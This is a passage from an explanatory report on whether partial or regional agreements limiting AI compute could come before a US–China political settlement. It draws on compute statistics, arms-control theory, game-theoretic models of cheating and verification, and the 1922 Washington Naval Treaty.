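# Can partial or regional AI compute agreements come before great-power rivalry is settled?

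## What a partial AI compute agreement is

A partial AI compute agreement is one in which some states or companies limit, or at least disclose, the computing power ("compute") they use for artificial intelligence, while other states, companies or activities stay outside it. Most of this compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, and developers need a great deal of it to build the strongest AI systems. A government that fears those systems, or fears that a rival will get them first, has a reason to want limits on compute. But the limits matter most in the United States and China, whose governments trust each other too little to accept a promise alone.

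Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate how long a halt to AI development would hold if some countries did not join. They think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are loose guesses by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Even so, the estimates explain why most proposals start with the United States and China, since a halt by both might last years rather than months.

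### Why chips are easier to limit than software

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Specialists measure its size in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the running time in seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 116 days to complete a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and 10,000 would take about 12 days.

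Negotiators can cap either the total FLOP used in a training run or the number of chips in one cluster. A FLOP cap forbids runs above a certain size no matter how long they take, while a chip cap only makes large runs slower.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert any stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice that of New York City. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. According to its *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

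Software is harder to regulate than chips because a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical and expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025), and a leading AI project needs thousands of them. For these reasons, Scher and colleagues think outsiders could check whether developers are complying with a limit on training.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises against relying on searches for data centres. A secret data centre may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so that several modest data centres can do the work of a large one. Chips, by contrast, come out of a few factories, where a monitor could count them before anyone could hide them.

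In an essay on countries that might refuse to join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, names the main firms in the AI chip supply chain. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, in only a couple of plants. Etching the chips' tiny circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory beside the processor that feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market. The last step, packaging, joins the processor and memory. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report.

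China is trying to reproduce every link of this chain. Huawei, its leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI expects growing Chinese memory production to shrink the gap in usable high-bandwidth memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. If that forecast is right, control over memory will matter less in a few years and control over advanced fabrication will matter more.

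A narrow supply chain does not by itself give the states along it a veto. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and distinguish between the country where a firm is headquartered and the country where it produces. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither headquarters nor production alone amounts to government control. A small state would need legal powers over the firm or the factory to use its place in the chain as leverage for an agreement, and it may not have them.

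Limits on chips also become less effective over time. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same compute, so a cap that prevents a dangerous model today may later allow an equally dangerous one. The MIRI team accepts that, in the extreme, research outside a coalition could cancel the coalition's compute advantage, but thinks this would take a state with few chips many years.

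### Who has the compute

The most recent estimate, which Epoch AI published on 27 October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production data. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. India has 1.6%, according to a Hindi-language explainer by ABP Live. The American share is still rising, and was reportedly 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China has a larger share of the number of chips, about 18%, but many of its chips are slow.

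*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count, supports this general picture, with about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China. It surveyed individual machines, while Epoch AI's later estimate of 10% for China is based on shipments, so the difference does not show that China's share fell.

The Chinese figure is the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese systems, which come from Epoch AI, as lower-bound estimates because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. This is a practical problem for an agreement because the parties would have to start from a declared stock, and a third of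 China's may have arrived by routes that nobody involved wants to disclose.

Developers can also use compute located outside their own country. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the compute available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Chinese customers rent about 1 million of these in other countries through cloud services, and IFP expects the rented amount to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A cap on clusters inside China would miss more than a fifth of the compute Chinese developers can use today, unless the host countries joined the agreement.

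A third way to count compute is by owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In theory, these five American companies could limit more compute than every government outside the United States.

### What a partial agreement can leave out

Some partial agreements include only some states. For example, a coalition of the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands might stop large training runs and refuse to supply chips to anyone who did not. Or the governments of Southeast Asia might form a regional zone and ban computing clusters above a certain size on their territory, whatever the great powers did elsewhere.

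A holdout is a state or company that stays outside the arrangement and could undermine it. The MIRI team lists several ways holdouts do damage even if they build nothing dangerous themselves. Monitoring them costs money, and that burden is heaviest for the small states a coalition would like to attract. Members can secretly move forbidden research to them. Firms inside the coalition lose business to less careful firms outside, and lobby their governments to stay out or leave. The team argues that a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies would control the chip supply so completely that no outsider could make state-of-the-art hardware. That seems right for new chips, but it depends on both rivals being members. A regional zone that includes neither would control only its own territory and the parts of the supply chain located there.

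Other agreements bind every relevant state but cover only some activities. Scher and colleagues propose a long-term agreement of this kind, in which states would ban training above a ceiling (10²⁴ FLOP in their draft) but keep using existing AI models. The parties would give up less than under a general limit on chips, but inspectors would have a harder job because the same chips can both train and run models.

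An agreement can also require only notification, without setting a limit. Two governments might notify each other before any training run above an agreed size and stay free to carry it out. This would not slow either side down, but it could give both a habit of reporting and a first set of figures to compare, which they would need for any later cap.

Finally, companies can make an agreement without governments. The five large owners of compute might promise one another not to rent out more than a fixed number of chips for a single training run. A pact among developers alone would cover less of the world's compute. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, although their share is growing.

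Real proposals mix these types. The MIRI draft, for instance, would start with some states and permanently exempt most uses of AI.

The parties to a partial compute agreement limit their own computing or open it to scrutiny. Several current projects have similar names but a different purpose. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies build AI infrastructure together to pull ahead. Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative described in *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), coordinates allies on semiconductors and critical minerals. Export controls also differ from a partial agreement, because one state imposes them on another and accepts no limit on its own computing. The same allies and control lists could later serve a partial agreement, but for now they serve great-power competition.

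### What a settlement between the United States and China would mean

A compute agreement limits one of the means by which rival states compete, but it may leave in place the disputes that make them rivals. A political settlement resolves those disputes. Arms-control theorists have long argued about which has to come first, and the argument easily becomes unclear if "settlement" means only better relations. For the United States and China, the term has a fairly definite meaning.

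The most serious dispute is over Taiwan. China regards the island as part of its territory and has not ruled out using force, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons and leaves open whether it would fight to defend it. A settlement would need an outcome, or at least a procedure, that both accept. China also sees US defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, and the US forces in the region, as an attempt to contain it. A settlement would also need some shared understanding of which of these forces and commitments stay.

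The third dispute is over technology controls, where American policy is changing. ServerNews reports that since January 2026 the US government has been willing to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips if American buyers do not lose out, the Chinese customers have procedures for complying with export rules, and the chips are independently tested in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in one year would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. IFP objects that making the chips would take scarce factory capacity from American customers. A settlement would replace this year-by-year bargaining with rules that both governments regard as final, which a summit or a tariff truce does not do.

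Two of these disputes, over Taiwan and over export controls, directly involve the chip supply chain. The factories that a monitor would have to watch are in Taiwan, and a coalition would use the export controls that anger China to keep chips from holdouts. A compute agreement can leave the status of Taiwan open, much as trade agreements do. But it would probably have to address export controls, because China is unlikely to help enforce a regime that still targets it.

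### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the parties can agree depends on their interests, and the uneven distribution of compute makes a bargain awkward. A freeze at present levels would lock in an American lead of about seven to one, while an equal ceiling would remove most of that lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American technological lead and that the political will for the plan does not exist.

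Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether parties keep an agreement, is partly a technical matter. Scher and Thiergart assume the political will exists and ask what inspectors could then do. They conclude that much is feasible, but most of the methods they describe would need years of development, and physical access to data centres would have to substitute for them until then. That access can also expose military and commercial secrets, so governments may refuse the access that would make the agreement checkable. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that good verification tools could help bring an agreement about, as has happened before.

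An agreement that the parties have signed and can check may still fail to last. A party with a large stock of chips may attempt breakout, which means exceeding the limit before the others can respond, and the others may then give up their own restraint if they doubt they can stop it. The agreement also weakens gradually as algorithms need less compute each year and new chip makers appear outside the original supply chain. Conversely, a modest duty to notify might survive for decades because nobody has much reason to break it, but without limiting anything.

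## Theory: must arms control wait for a political settlement?

Strategists have argued for decades about whether rivals can limit their weapons while they are still rivals. Colin Gray, a British strategist influential in the US Defense Department, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that they cannot. Sibylle Bauer gives the usual summary of his argument, which is that states can get arms control only when they do not need it. Gray called this the arms control paradox. If he was right, the United States and China could not agree on a compute limit that mattered until they had settled their disputes, and by then they would hardly need one.

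### Gray's paradox

Gray argued that governments buy weapons because they have quarrels, and that a government that expects to need a weapon against an enemy will not sign it away to that enemy. On this view, enemies either fail to agree or agree on limits that barely constrain either side. Once the quarrel ends, both can easily cut their forces, but they would probably have done so without a treaty. In Gray's words, the hostility that creates the need for arms control "is the very reason why arms control must fail" (quoted in Payne 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*).

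Gray drew his evidence from the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and from the long US–Soviet negotiations on nuclear missiles. Payne adds that the United States largely failed to move Soviet forces towards what it considered a stable posture until the Soviet Union collapsed, and that arms control had little or nothing to do with the collapse. He also cites Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who concluded that the political relationship shaped arms control much more than the other way round.

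Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies the argument to the present. The United States wants stability, meaning roughly the existing international order. China and Russia, he argues, want to replace that order and are building up their forces to do it, so they have no reason to accept limits on those forces. His main historical example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles. American officials hoped that if Moscow had fewer defences to overcome, it would not need a larger missile force. The greatest Soviet buildup of large missiles able to strike American forces came afterwards. Trachtenberg also points to Soviet and Russian violations of several treaties. He accepts talks but wants to keep them from becoming negotiations, because Washington tends to delay or cancel weapons programmes while it negotiates.

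Dodge (2026) makes the newest version of the case in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. She lists five beliefs that she considers false, including that negotiating improves relations and that American restraint produces restraint elsewhere. Against the belief about restraint, she notes that the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and Russia still signed an agreement in May 2002 to reduce offensive forces. This counts against the idea that missile defences always provoke a buildup. But Washington and Moscow were on fairly good terms in 2002, and under Gray's own theory, good relations would explain the reductions. Payne, Trachtenberg and Dodge all write for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

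Gray's claim that friends do not need arms control may not hold for AI. The United States does not fear British nuclear weapons, because it does not expect Britain to use them against it. But an AI system that its developers could not control would be dangerous whoever built it, and a US–China settlement would not remove that danger. Friendly states might still need a compute limit, much as they need common rules for aircraft. The other half of Gray's paradox, that enemies cannot agree to arms control, is the harder problem for a partial agreement.

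### What enemies have in common

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published the classic opposing view in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) quotes their three aims for arms control: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it comes, and to reduce what states pay to prepare for it. States can share these aims while remaining enemies, because neither side gains from an accidental war or from buying weapons that only cancel out the other side's new ones.

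Schelling thought two sides could share an interest in cooperating and still fail to agree, because each also wants the best deal for itself. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, uses this trade-off to explain why the great powers now show so little interest in arms control. Their leaders do not think failure to agree will harm them much, and nothing since the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 has frightened them as badly. They also fear that if they look eager, the other side will demand more. A Russian official who wants nuclear limits must persuade colleagues who would rather withhold them as leverage over Ukraine. Weisiger suggests that China may ignore the hotline to Washington because Americans say it is important.

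This supports Gray's view, since political disputes can stop a negotiation long before it reaches inspections, but it is a weaker claim than Gray's. Weisiger thinks a severe enough scare could change the calculation even if the relationship stayed the same, although he doubts that every kind of crisis would. A nuclear crisis over Ukraine might instead persuade Moscow that brinkmanship works.

The two camps also disagree about what arms control is for. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, traces that disagreement to different theories of why wars start:

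- People who blame arms industries and the militarism they encourage want disarmament. They accept small steps, so long as each leads to another.
- People who blame weapons that reward a first strike want stability. They would ban those weapons permanently and allow others that strengthen deterrence.
- People who blame aggressive states want advantage. They use a treaty to hold back the aggressor, and leave it when it stops being useful.

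Schelling and Halperin advocated stability. Trachtenberg describes Moscow as seeking advantage and Washington as being duped because it wanted stability. In Maurer's account of the ABM Treaty, some American officials also sought advantage. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed American technology would eventually produce the better missile defence. In 1969 they planned a dozen sites, but the Senate approved the first phase only after the vice president broke a tied vote. Laird and Packard then supported strict limits, because these would hold the Soviet Union to the level of missile defence that Congress would fund. The State Department wanted the same limits because it thought missile defences were dangerous no matter who had them. Both factions accepted a treaty that permitted research and included a right to withdraw.

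Similarly, rivals can sign the same text for incompatible reasons. Washington might accept a compute cap to preserve its lead, while Beijing might accept it to gain time for its chip industry. They could not both be right about who would benefit in the long run, but they could sign without knowing which of them was. Whichever side later decides it guessed wrong, however, will want to leave.

### What would count as evidence

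Gray's side judges a treaty by what happened afterward. It failed if the adversary kept building or cheated, or if relations stayed hostile. Schelling's side compares what happened with what would have happened without the treaty. By that test, a limit can succeed even if both governments detest each other throughout, as long as it reduces their spending or the risk of war. Trachtenberg would therefore see the Soviet buildup after 1972 as strong evidence of failure. A follower of Schelling would find it weak evidence, and would want to know how many missiles Moscow would have built if it had faced an American missile defence.

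The best evidence against Gray would be a treaty that took away something a party valued and that the parties kept while remaining just as hostile. A sceptic can always say that a limit which held was unimportant, or that relations must have been better than they looked, which risks making the argument circular. For the test to be fair, we have to judge what is important before we know the outcome. Schelling's side can be tested too, because if enemies often share an interest in limits, they should reach agreements fairly often, at least where cheating is easy to see.

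The 1960 *Daedalus* issue *Arms Control* printed an essay by Schelling on reciprocal measures alongside one by William T. R. Fox on the political and diplomatic prerequisites. Hedley Bull, another of the founding theorists, tried to treat the technical and political sides together, and *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recommends returning to an approach like his. A more recent attempt to combine the two sides uses game theory, and its results suggest that each camp is partly right.

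### A model of cheating

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the inspections needed to verify an arms control agreement can also prevent one, because an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see how to win a war. Militaries consumed about 2.2% of world output in 2016, and two rivals could in principle negotiate the result that an arms race would give them and save the money. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but the paper finds it incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by admitting inspectors.

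Their model has two states. A monitors, and B might arm. In each period they bargain over disputed issues worth 1 in total. A can respond to B's arming with war, sanctions or an arms buildup of her own. The symbols, slightly simplified from the original, are these:

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ = 0.95, everything in dispute, now and in all future periods, is worth 1/(1−δ) = 20.
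- k is what B pays for one period's attempt to arm.
- λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. If it does, A finds out at once.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- W is the value to B of its position after it has armed successfully.
- V is the value to B of its position if A catches it and the deal ends.
- S is the surplus, meaning what A and B together save by keeping the deal instead of returning to arming or conflict.

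Suppose that A relies on spies, satellites and other means that need no help from B. A deal is then possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat: B spends k for a probability λ of improving its position from V to W in the next period. The left-hand side is what B risks losing, which is a reward for restraint that can be as large as the whole surplus S. A withdraws this reward if it learns that B has cheated. A learns this if B succeeds, which has probability λ, or if B fails but A detects the attempt, which has probability τ(1−λ).

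Coe and Vaynman derive the condition in their appendix by comparing honesty with a single act of cheating. Let D be the value to B of being in the deal from the next period on. Honesty gives B δD. Cheating gives B −k + δ[λW + (1−λ)(τV + (1−τ)D)], because B either succeeds, fails and is caught and so loses the deal, or fails unnoticed and keeps it. The most A can offer is D = V + S. Substituting this value and rearranging gives the inequality above.

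### The size of the prize

Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ = 0.95, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and S = 3. If successful cheating gains B 6 (W − V = 6), the temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 6 = 1.04. The expected loss is 0.57 + 2.28τ, which is at least as large as the temptation only if A detects a failed attempt at least about 21% of the time in each period. If successful cheating gains B 15, the temptation rises to 2.75 and the necessary detection rate to about 96%.

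The table shows the lowest sufficient detection rate for several prizes, with surpluses of 3 and 6. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real state.

| Gain from successful cheating (W − V) | Detection needed if S = 3 | Detection needed if S = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21% | 0% |
| 10 | 54% | 14% |
| 15 | 96% | 35% |
| 18 | no rate is enough | 48% |

Since everything in dispute is worth 20, a gain of 6 is 30% of the total and a gain of 15 is 75%. B is equally trustworthy in both cases, and A always assumes that B will cheat if cheating pays. Two governments with the same distrust and the same satellites could therefore agree to limit one weapon but be unable to limit another, because the second would change the balance of power more.

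This directly answers Trachtenberg. Coe and Vaynman say that a state's aggressive aims do not matter if the other side would immediately detect and respond to its cheating. Such aims may increase W, and so require better monitoring, but they do not rule out a deal. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a state that already faces a hundred than to one that faces none. By the same reasoning, a compute cap that left both sides with strong AI systems would be easier to enforce than one that would leave a cheater with the only strong system.

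Two officials could accept the same model and the same estimate of detection and still disagree about whether a compute limit can work, because they hold different beliefs about AI. A government that expects superintelligence to give its owner lasting control over its rivals will put W − V close to the full 20. In the example with S = 3, no monitoring would then be good enough. A government that expects its own engineers to lose control of the system would put W far lower and S higher, since an unrestrained race would be a disaster for everyone. If W − V is small enough, B would not cheat even without monitoring.

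The surplus column also shows how the fear that Weisiger describes could help. When the prize is 15, doubling the loss from having no deal lowers the required detection rate from 96% to 35%. But a surplus of S = 3 is already a fairly pessimistic assumption, because it makes sense only if the alternative to a deal is conflict or an expensive arms race. If A would tolerate B's arming, a deal would save the two sides only the expected cost of the arming, about 0.4 with these numbers.

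How quickly A can detect and respond also matters. With λ = 0.2, B has a one-in-five chance of finishing before A can react, so even perfect detection fails once the gain passes about 15.5 with S = 3. Coe and Vaynman avoid this problem by assuming very short periods, in which λ and k are tiny. If A could check and respond four times as often, while B still took as long to arm and each shorter attempt cost a quarter as much, the required detection rate for a gain of 15 would fall from 96% to about 22% per check. A compute agreement would likewise benefit from monitors who can notice a large training run within days and governments that can act before it ends.

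Dodge's strongest objection is that democracies often see violations and do nothing, because leaders who signed a treaty do not want to admit that it has failed. In the model, A always withdraws the reward when she detects cheating. If she did so only half the time, a 60% detection rate would deter B no better than a 30% rate does when she always responds. Better sensors would not fix this, so an agreement would need penalties that governments had settled in advance and would find hard to avoid imposing.

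### When inspectors learn too much

If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can admit inspectors or hand over data. Detection then improves from τ to a higher rate, τₒ. But A may also learn things that would help her in a war or an arms race. Let M be what A could get from conflict after B has opened up. An agreement with inspections must meet two conditions at once. To deter secret cheating, it needs

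δ[λ + τₒ(1−λ)]Sₒ ≥ −k + δλ[W − Vₒ],

where Vₒ is what B gets if A punishes it while it is still open to inspection, and Sₒ is the surplus measured against the outcome of that punishment. To keep A from exploiting what she sees, and B from expelling the inspectors and arming openly, it also needs

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ).

The right-hand side is the total value available. The left-hand side is the sum of what each state could get by breaking the deal, plus the 1 that the states divide in the current period. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the benefits can satisfy both states. Coe and Vaynman call the tension between the two conditions the transparency–security trade-off. More openness raises τₒ, which makes the cheating condition easier to meet, but it also raises M, which makes the other condition harder to meet.

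In the invented example, inspections can improve A's position in a conflict by at most S + k/δ − λ(W − V). This limit is about 1.9 for a prize of 6 and about 0.1 for a prize of 15, so with the larger prize inspectors could learn almost nothing of military use. A large prize therefore requires the monitor to see nearly everything when the monitored state can safely show hardly anything. The leaked information also gives B more reason to arm. If inspections shift 1 unit of value from B's position to A's, the detection rate needed for the prize of 6 rises from 21% to 29%, because a B that A catches is now worse off and has more to gain from arming.

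Without any such leak, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With a leak, whether a deal is possible depends on how much openness a given level of confidence requires. They expect the trade-off to be worse for weapons that are small, quick to make, scattered over many sites or easy to mistake for civilian goods, and when the sites hold other secrets. A ban on producing nuclear material would need inspections at a few large, slow plants, while a ban on turning the material into bombs could need inspections at many military bases. A state with a free press and civilian-owned plants also has fewer secrets to lose than one where the military runs the plants.

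AI compute has features from both sides of this list. Chip factories are few, and companies own most of them, as well as most large data centres. But the chips are dual-use, and an inspector at a data centre might learn about military customers or steal an AI model. The theoretical model therefore implies that limits are more workable if monitors can check them remotely or at a chip factory than if they must look inside a training run. Inspections would expose less in a regional zone of states without secret AI programmes, so those states could probably accept more of them.

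Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War, and find a severe trade-off in each. Gray might still have rejected their method. According to Payne, he insisted that there are no "nondescript countries A and B", because leaders with different histories judge risks differently. The model also assumes that both sides know each other's costs and chances, and that country A knows as soon as country B succeeds. Nobody knows these values for AI, and a developer could keep a breakthrough secret for months. Amy Nelson uses "arms control paradox" in a different sense, to mean that uncertainty about new technologies makes agreements both more urgent and harder to reach.

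Arms control does not logically require a political settlement, but relations between the rivals still affect whether an agreement is possible. A hostile state has more use for what its inspectors learn, so its rival has more reason to fear inspections. A crisis hotline or a few years of restraint over Taiwan could reduce that fear somewhat without resolving who governs the island. Gray's paradox is most convincing for limits on a decisive weapon that only intrusive inspections can check, and much less so for modest limits that satellites or factory records can confirm.

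### Whether openness calms a race

Inspectors can also change how two states compete, even if they catch no cheating. A government that learns how far ahead or behind it is may race harder or give up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model how two states that want the same dangerous technology choose between speed and safety.

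Each state has a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The better performer is more likely to win, and a number m, called decisiveness, determines how much more likely. State 1's chance of winning is e^(m(x₁−s₁)) divided by the sum of that term and the same term for state 2. Each state has an even chance of winning if m is zero, while even a slight lead makes winning almost certain if m is very large. The winner deploys the technology, and a disaster follows with probability 1 minus the winner's s.

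Each state in the model values its own safe victory at 1, a safe victory by its rival at 1 − η, and a disaster at 0, where η is the level of enmity. At η = 1, a state is indifferent between a disaster and its rival's safe victory. Higher enmity never makes either state safer in the model.

Learning the gap in capability between them can make states either more or less careful. If the gap is wide, the state behind sees little point in cutting back on safety and the leader has no need to. States that discover a narrow gap sacrifice safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the slightest lead decides the race, the leader's level of safety equals the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a disaster risk of 50%, and a gap of 0.1 gives a risk of 89%.

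Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. In their simulation with high enmity, the switch happens when decisiveness (m) is about 6. They suggest that openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which investments will succeed, and can do harm near the end.

Their historical examples illustrate the model but do not test it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Openness might have prevented some of that rush. But the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 revealed that the race was close, which led President Eisenhower to speed up a programme he had treated as a low priority.

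A duty to notify large training runs could reduce or increase the pressure to cut corners. A register of chips would show a wide American lead, which in this model might persuade both sides that cutting corners was pointless. A register of what the newest AI systems can do might show a gap of only months and encourage both to hurry. Negotiators who want a modest first step would therefore have reason to begin by registering hardware. But the model does not include agreements. It treats what each state knows as given, and a government that learned it was far behind might build more chips, which the model does not allow.

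### States that stay outside

Most of these theories involve two states, but a partial compute agreement also has to deal with holdouts. Economists have studied that problem mainly in environmental policy. Emery-Xu and colleagues connect the two in a version of their model where the loser of a race can also cause disasters. Each state then takes less care, because it bears the full burden of its own caution while its rival gets some of the benefit. They compare this with air pollution, where governments have cut sulphur emissions further than nitrogen oxides since 1985 because more of the benefit of sulphur cuts stays at home.

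In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked which coalitions can survive when no authority can force states to join. A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Barrett found that stable coalitions tend to be large only when cooperation achieves little more than states would achieve alone.

Suppose each of ten states can make a cut that takes 2.5 from its own payoff and adds 1 to every state's, including its own. If all ten make the cut, each comes out 7.5 ahead. But only a coalition of three is stable. Each member gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and if one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop. A fourth state would gain 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it gets 3 by staying out.

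*Climate Clubs* (2015), by William Nordhaus, proposed a remedy in which members charge a tariff on goods from countries that stay outside. Nordhaus found that without penalties only coalitions with minimal emission cuts were stable, while fairly small trade penalties could hold together a large coalition with substantial cuts. In the ten-state example, any penalty above 1.5 makes joining the better choice for every outsider. Some draft AI treaties have adopted the idea.

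The penalty is less reliable in a race with a winner than it is for emissions. A country outside a climate agreement enjoys the cleaner air and hopes that the members continue, but one outside a compute agreement may also get a chance to overtake the members while they hold back. If that chance is worth 6 in the example, the penalty has to exceed 7.5, which is all that a state gains from full cooperation. One country's extra emissions also cancel only part of what the others achieve, and the others can respond the following year, whereas tariffs might no longer work against a holdout that has won a decisive AI race.

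Other differences favour a compute agreement. Barrett's problem is hardest when many states must contribute, and very few can train the strongest AI systems. A state that fears an accident in its own laboratories also gets much of the benefit of its own caution, as with cuts to sulphur emissions. The most important difference is that states that control the supply of advanced chips can refuse to sell them to outsiders, whereas a climate club cannot stop outsiders from burning coal. Refusing sales penalises a holdout and also makes it less likely to win, which reduces what it can expect to gain by staying out. But the holdout can still use the chips it already has.

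## History: limits agreed between rivals

Over the past century, rival states have several times agreed to limit weapons while still disputing other issues. This suggests that arms control need not wait for a political settlement. But most of these agreements came with side deals about territory or alliances, and all left some weapons unrestricted.

### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building expensive new battleships. American officials saw Japan as the main threat to American colonies in the Pacific and to trade with China. Britain had an alliance with Japan that might have drawn it into a war against the United States. In February 1922, the three powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty limited battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers.

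The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) lists every capital ship each party could keep and caps the tonnage of the ships that would eventually replace them. The table rounds the figures to the nearest thousand tons.

| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Tonnage of those ships | Later capital-ship ceiling | Aircraft-carrier ceiling |
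|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 501,000 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,000 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,000 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 218,000 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 180,000 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ceilings set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan had asked for 10:10:7, and the US Navy had wanted 10:10:5. The parties also abandoned their building programmes. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make most surplus ships unfit for war, and another year to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets.

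In return for its lower ceiling, Japan got an agreement that the three Pacific powers would not build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. This would have made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes it as a substantial Japanese advantage in Northeast Asia. Negotiators could likewise offset an unequal compute ceiling with a different kind of concession, such as relief from export controls.

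The conference also settled some political disputes. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) describes the conference's aim as a new order in the Asia-Pacific. The Four-Power Treaty replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance with an agreement among the United States, Britain, France and Japan to consult one another in a crisis. The Nine-Power Treaty committed its signatories to respect China's territory and give all countries equal access to trade there. Japan also returned Shandong province to China and agreed to withdraw its troops from Siberia. But the Nine-Power Treaty recognised Japan's dominant position in Manchuria and had no means of enforcement, so it left open how far Japan would expand into China.

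The naval treaty did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman find that officials in London, Paris and Washington thought inspections were unnecessary, because shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in plain view. Spies could not detect a small excess of tonnage, but the British Admiralty did not think a small excess would matter and expected to notice a large one.

The five powers also restricted the supply of warships to countries outside the treaty. Their shipyards could build warships for outsiders only within the treaty's size limits, and each government had to tell the others about any such contract. No party could sell or give its own warships to a foreign navy. A compute agreement would need similar rules, or members could sell their surplus chips to a country that hadn't joined.

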